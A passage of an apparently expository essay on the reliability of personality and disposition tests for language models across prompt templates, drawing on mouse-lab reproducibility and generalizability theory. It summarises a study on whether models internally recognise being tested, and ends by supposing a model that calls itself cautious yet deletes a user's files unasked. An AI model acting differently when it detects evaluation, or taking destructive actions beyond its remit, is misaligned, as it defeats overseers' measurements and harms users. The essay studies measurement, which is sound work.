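Several studies found that larger models vary less. Tosato and colleagues reported that variation clearly declined with size, and Serapio-García and colleagues found better reliability in larger models. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reordered the options of a political questionnaire in four ways. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were sensitive to the order, while those with 70 billion or more were robust.

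The evidence about newer models is less consistent. GPT-5.4 was among the most repeatable models that Shao and colleagues tested, and changed least between languages, but Kimi-K2 was less repeatable and changed more. Tosato and colleagues found that generating a chain of reasoning before answering, as many recent models do, generally increased the variation between runs. They had to raise the temperature to 0.6 for that comparison, so some of the variation came from chance rather than from question order.

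Larger models may also vary less because their scores are more extreme. A model that answers 5 to every statement about being considerate cannot score higher, and a slight change in wording may not lower its score. Tosato and colleagues mention this possibility because the larger models' scores often lay outside the usual human range.

As with mouse strains, smaller variation doesn't make a ranking more reliable if the differences between models shrink in proportion. This is a realistic concern because Shao and colleagues found that most of their nine models scored fairly high on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and that the two Claude models had nearly identical profiles.

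## Testing with many templates, and where the comparison with mice fails

A researcher can find out whether a comparison between two models depends on the template by repeating the test with many templates. This is like running a mouse experiment in several laboratories, except that it requires more requests to a model rather than more mice and staff. The researcher still has to choose the templates carefully, because testing with ten that share the same peculiarity is little better than testing with one.

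### Choosing the templates

The researcher first has to decide which wordings the claim should cover. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) defines a disposition as something researchers infer from a model's behavior across many prompts, contexts and tasks. On that definition, the claim that Model A is more agreeable than Model B covers any reasonable way of asking. A company that will use only one template has a narrower question and can test the models in that template alone.

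Researchers disagree about how wide the range of variants should be. Messing requires every variant to measure the same thing, so he keeps the task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method fixed. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, accept any variant that researchers might realistically design, including five sets of answer symbols such as 1–5 and A–E. Messing's rule avoids mixing different questions, but its results hold for only one answer format. Replacing numbers with letters hardly changes the meaning of a questionnaire, so a general claim about agreeableness ought to hold for both formats.

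Next, the researcher writes several versions of each part of the template and, before seeing any results, picks combinations at random. Choosing in advance matters because templates are easy to try. Messing cites Baumann and colleagues (2025), who found that someone free to choose the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68 percent of statistically significant effects.

Every model then answers every item in every chosen template (a crossed design), so that the effect of a template isn't mistaken for a difference between models. *Brittlebench* (2026) instead nests rewordings within items, so each item has its own set. This design can measure how much rewording matters overall, but not whether one template moves all of a model's answers in the same direction, which would change its trait score.

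If the model's answers are partly random, the researcher should also collect several answers per template. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that a single answer per prompt mixes chance with the effect of the prompt, which can make prompts seem more important than they are.

### How many templates, and how different

The earlier model of one laboratory's result also works for the difference between two language models. If both answer the same n items in k templates, their average difference has a variance of

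τ²/k + σᵢ²/n + σᵣ²/(k × n)

τ is the standard deviation of the true difference between templates, σᵢ measures how much the difference depends on the item, and σᵣ measures the remaining scatter. With unlimited items, only the first term matters. If τ is 0.5 points on a five-point scale, one template would still leave a typical error of 0.5, while ten independent templates would reduce it to 0.5 ÷ √10, or about 0.16.

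The table shows what happens with fewer items, if σᵢ is 0.5 and σᵣ is 1.

| Templates | Items | Requests per model | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4 different items in each | 40 | 0.24 |
| 10 | The same 40 items in each | 400 | 0.18 |

Spreading 40 items over ten templates halves the error without adding requests. But four items per template are too few to show how the models compare in any one template, so this design estimates the average well but doesn't reliably show how much the results vary between templates.

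The spread of the differences across templates matters as well as their average. Suppose Model A scores 0.2 points higher than Model B on average and τ is 0.5. A hundred templates would estimate that average to within about 0.05, so the researcher could be confident that it is above zero. Yet Model B would still score higher in about a third of templates, and testing more templates would not change that. Someone who will use the models with one particular template needs to know this, so the researcher should report the difference in every template, or at least its standard deviation and how often it reverses. Ten templates give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the estimate is 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.91.

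These calculations assume that the templates are independent. Ten paraphrases with the same instructions and the same 1-to-5 scale share whatever effect the instructions and scale have. If the departures of any two templates from the overall average have a correlation of ρ, averaging over k templates leaves a variance of

τ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With ten templates and a ρ of 0.9, the typical error is 0.48, compared with 0.16 if the templates were independent. The ten therefore give about the same precision as 1.1 independent templates. Similarly, mixing mice from several breeding sites achieved little because the sites hardly differed.

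Schwager and colleagues provide some evidence about which parts of a template to vary. They gave 13 small open models two personality questionnaires and asked them to answer as one of five described people. For each person and statement, they took five versions each of the description, the instructions, the statement and the answer symbols, and combined them in every possible way to get 625 prompts with the same meaning. In most models, changing the instructions or symbols moved the answers further than paraphrasing the description or the statement. A test that only paraphrased the questionnaire items, which is the obvious way to get many templates, would have missed the larger influences in most of these models.

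Counting every combination as a separate template can also overstate how many independent templates a study has. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave 12 models ten survey questions about values in 30 templates, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten ways of describing the respondent. If tone causes most of the variation, the 30 templates give little more information than three would.

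### Multi-prompt studies since 2024

In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi and colleagues called for testing models with many instruction templates. According to *GYROval* (2026), they found that models' rankings often changed with the template. On 10 of 25 tasks, agreement between the rankings was below 0.55 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical order). On 15 tasks, at least one pair of templates gave rankings with a negative correlation. The first figure is better evidence, because many templates make many pairs, and one pair may disagree by chance.

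*State of What Art?* recommends that developers average a model's scores over many prompts to learn how robust it is, and that people choosing a model for a particular application compare models using each one's best prompt. A disposition test has no best prompt, because it has no correct answers. Choosing the template in which each model seems most agreeable would make the models look more agreeable than they usually are.

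*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduced PromptEval, which uses a limited number of evaluations to estimate how a model's scores are distributed over more than 100 prompts. A researcher can estimate, for example, the score that a model exceeds in nine out of ten templates, without running every item in every template. The researcher still has to choose the templates.

Later studies compared the effect of the template with the differences researchers wanted to measure. Schwager and colleagues estimated how much of the variation they could explain came from the described person and how much from the four parts of the prompt. For many statements, the prompt accounted for more than half, even in some of the largest models tested (14 billion parameters). But these models were small, and the study compared the probabilities of the answer options, a method that Hua and colleagues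 say exaggerates prompt sensitivity. The results also concern differences between described people, so they don't show how often changing the template would reverse a comparison between models.

Nguyen and Ahmad did compare models. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across repeated answers to the standard deviation across templates, then divided the sum by the spread between models. In 49 of 117 cases this ratio was above 1, so the noise was larger than the differences the survey was meant to detect.

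The ratio probably overstates the problem for someone comparing models in the same template, because it counts every change in a model's answers as noise, even changes that all the models share. The friendly and combative tones each tended to move the models in the same direction. The ratio also describes a test in one template, and averaging over several would reduce the noise, though not as much as averaging over 30 independent templates would.

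### Generalizability theory

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out generalizability theory in 1972 to deal with human test scores that depend on the choice of questions, raters and occasions. Each of these conditions is called a facet. Researchers estimate how much each facet and each combination of facets contributes to the error in a score, then use those estimates to predict how reliable a different design would be, such as one with fewer questions and more raters.

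For a disposition test with k templates and n items, the generalizability coefficient is

model variance ÷ (model variance + model-by-template variance/k + model-by-item variance/n + remaining variance/(k × n))

The coefficient is close to 1 if the models would keep nearly the same relative positions with new templates and items, and close to 0 if their positions mostly reflect the particular set used. Its formula leaves out template shifts. A claim about one model's level, such as "Model A scores 4.2 for agreeableness", requires a second coefficient, which is usually lower because it includes those shifts as error.

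The number of separate effects grows quickly as more factors are crossed. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crossed patients with rating models, templates, answer formats and one more facet, and so had to estimate 31 effects (2⁵ − 1). The researchers in that study wanted to measure the patients, and the models were a source of error, whereas a disposition test measures the models.

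*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) uses the theory to examine whether larger language models are better at recognizing when they are being tested. Researchers measure this by comparing a model's internal activity on prompts that announce a test with its activity on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Two published studies disagreed about whether the measure rises or falls with model size. Noël wrote six framings of each kind of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs, and applied every pair to four Qwen2.5 models. The measure rose with size for 21 pairs and fell for 15, and both published results lay within the range of results from these pairs.

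The generalizability coefficient for a single pair was 0.018, far below the conventional target of 0.80. More test items could raise it only to 0.021, because the main source of error was the interaction between model and framing. More framings could raise it to 0.541, which is still too low because the four models differed so little on average. If models differ by as much as the published studies suggest, about nine framings would be enough.

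That figure depends on treating the pairs as independent, but they reuse the same 12 framings. The coefficient for all 36 pairs was 0.629 when the analysis ignored this reuse and 0.257 when it accounted for it. On the stricter analysis, a researcher would need 56 framings of the prompts that announce a test. The main results come from only four models and are based on internal activity instead of answers, so nine is at best a rough guide for questionnaires.

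Templates aren't always the largest source of error. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models on four safety benchmarks in four scaffolds (the instructions and software around a model). The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 58.8 percent of the variance, so which model looked safer depended heavily on the benchmark. The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.879. We can conclude little about these models from an interval that wide, which shows how hard it is to estimate a coefficient from only five models.

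In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, prompts accounted for only 2.7 percent of the error variance in the average score, while differences between questions within a subject accounted for 72.2 percent. Extra requests were therefore best used to ask more questions, adding prompts only when the questions ran out. He recommends a small pilot that crosses every facet to find where the error lies. In his safety data, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, each repeated eight times, cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the cost.

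### The same problem in experiments on people

Results can also depend on the design of an experiment when the subjects are people. In *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) looked for studies that had randomly assigned people from the same population to different experiments on the same hypothesis, and found two. One tested five hypotheses about topics such as moral judgment and negotiation, each in 12 or 13 designs, and then repeated all the experiments. The other used 45 designs to test whether competition affects moral behavior.

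Together these studies gave 11 estimates of τ, the standard deviation of the true effect across designs. The estimates ranged from 0.14 to 0.78, with a median of 0.23, in units of Cohen's d (the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation among individuals). With a τ of 0.23, a true effect that averaged 0.3 would reverse direction in about one design in ten.

Changing the participants mattered less. In projects that repeated one design in many places, the median τ was 0.06 across the 46 estimates in the same units. Holzmeister and colleagues caution that those projects mostly tested similar groups of Western students and included many effects that may not exist, so little variation would be expected. The evidence on designs is also limited, since the 11 estimates concern only six hypotheses.

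Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that researchers who use a single design could multiply their standard error by a typical factor for heterogeneity. Their data give a factor of about two, but they consider it too early to recommend a number. A fixed factor also has a problem similar to that of γ in mice, because the right factor depends on the precision of the experiment. With a τ of 0.23, the right factor is about 1.5 for an experiment with 50 people per group and about 3.8 for one with 500 per group. Adding τ² to the variance of the estimate avoids this problem.

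They prefer large experiments that vary designs, populations and analyses according to a plan published in advance. But they also list standardizing methods as a way to reduce heterogeneity, so a disagreement like the one between Würbel and his critics exists in research on people.

### Where the comparison with mice fails

The comparison between prompt templates and mouse laboratories is an argument by analogy, not a research finding, and no published work seems to apply Würbel's argument to templates. Voudouris (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, urges AI researchers to adopt methods from the study of animal minds, but mainly because tests designed for people may not suit animals or models.

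In the nearest published argument, *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) takes a warning about language research that Herbert Clark gave psychologists in 1973 and applies it to GPT-4. Two experimenters using different lists of words could reach opposite conclusions about whether people handle nouns or verbs better. Both results could be statistically significant, because the usual test allows for a different sample of people but not a different sample of words. Kafkafi and his colleagues made the same point about laboratories by treating them as a random sample.

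A template also isn't quite the counterpart of a laboratory. The three laboratories of 1999 shared a protocol, and a template is part of the protocol. Changing it is more like changing the maze, so the human studies of different designs are a closer match. The counterpart of a laboratory's air and staff would be the computers and software that run the model. Messing cites a study in which these made accuracy vary between runs with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points, even at a temperature of zero. In Noël's analysis, processing choices that published descriptions leave out accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance, more than any other single source.

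#### Cost and sampling

Someone testing language models can usually run ten templates in an afternoon, whereas repeating a mouse experiment in other laboratories is harder. They therefore have less need for substitutes such as heterogenization or a borrowed γ.

In another way, sampling templates is harder than sampling laboratories. One could list the existing mouse laboratories and draw some at random, but nobody can list every reasonable template, so any estimate of τ depends partly on which templates the writer thought of. A researcher who includes bizarre wordings will get a large τ, and one who changes only a few adjectives will get a small one. Using templates from published studies, as Schwager and colleagues mostly did, at least ties the estimate to what researchers do in practice.

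#### Prompts that change the disposition

A prompt can legitimately change how a model behaves. If a company tells a model to act as a strict auditor, a lower agreeableness score correctly describes the model in that role. Averaging it with the score of a model told to comfort customers would hide a real difference, as averaging results from enriched and bare cages can. Schwager and colleagues point out that the prompt both contains the question and defines who is answering. A mouse's cage also affects its behavior, but an experimenter can move the mouse to a different maze without changing its cage.

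Researchers can separate the effect of a role from the effect of its wording by combining each role with each of several templates. *EigenBench* (2025), a test of models' values, divides the variance in its scores between the model and the role assigned in the prompt. However, its formula for the role's share also includes the interaction between role and model. A large share could therefore mean that roles shift all models' scores alike or that they change the models' ranking. Only a change in ranking would undermine a comparison between models in the same role.

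#### Rearing and versions

A language model has no counterpart to a mouse's rearing. Every new conversation starts from the same trained model unless the system carries over memories of earlier ones, so two laboratories with identical software and settings can test copies of the same model. This makes it much easier to trace a difference in their results to the template.

However, models change between versions, and the provider of a commercial model may update it without telling anyone. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore give the dates on which they collected their answers, and they found no sign of a change when they checked against later data. Inbred strains also change, though more slowly. Asimov Press' *Model Organisms Are Not Static* suggests that genetic differences may partly explain why researchers in 2006 could not reproduce the stress levels that a 1993 study had found in mice. A researcher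 can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of an open model, since the copy doesn't change.

#### Agreement without a trait

Agreement across templates does not show that a test measured the intended trait. A model that tends to agree with any statement could score high on agreeableness in every template if the questionnaire has too few reversed items. *Machine individuality* (2026) tries to separate such habits from more specific dispositions. It had models rate words repeatedly, then distinguished a model's general tendency to rate high or low from its unusual ratings of particular words.

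A model can also give stable answers because it ignores part of the prompt. Schwager and colleagues found that the answers of the smallest Llama model they tested hardly changed when they reworded the description of a person or replaced that person with someone else. Noël found a related problem with the measure of whether models recognize a test. When Noël scrambled the labels that gave the measure its meaning, the scores were still 70 to 116 percent of the published ones, probably because the two kinds of test item differed in format and vocabulary.

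Even a wide range of questionnaire templates can't show how a model behaves, because all of them ask the model about itself. *Stated values, revealed habits*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that direct questions about ethical dilemmas often fail to predict what models do, since training rewards answers that please people. If so, a model could describe itself as cautious in a hundred templates and still delete a user's files without asking. A researcher would have to give the model access to files and observe what it does with them.
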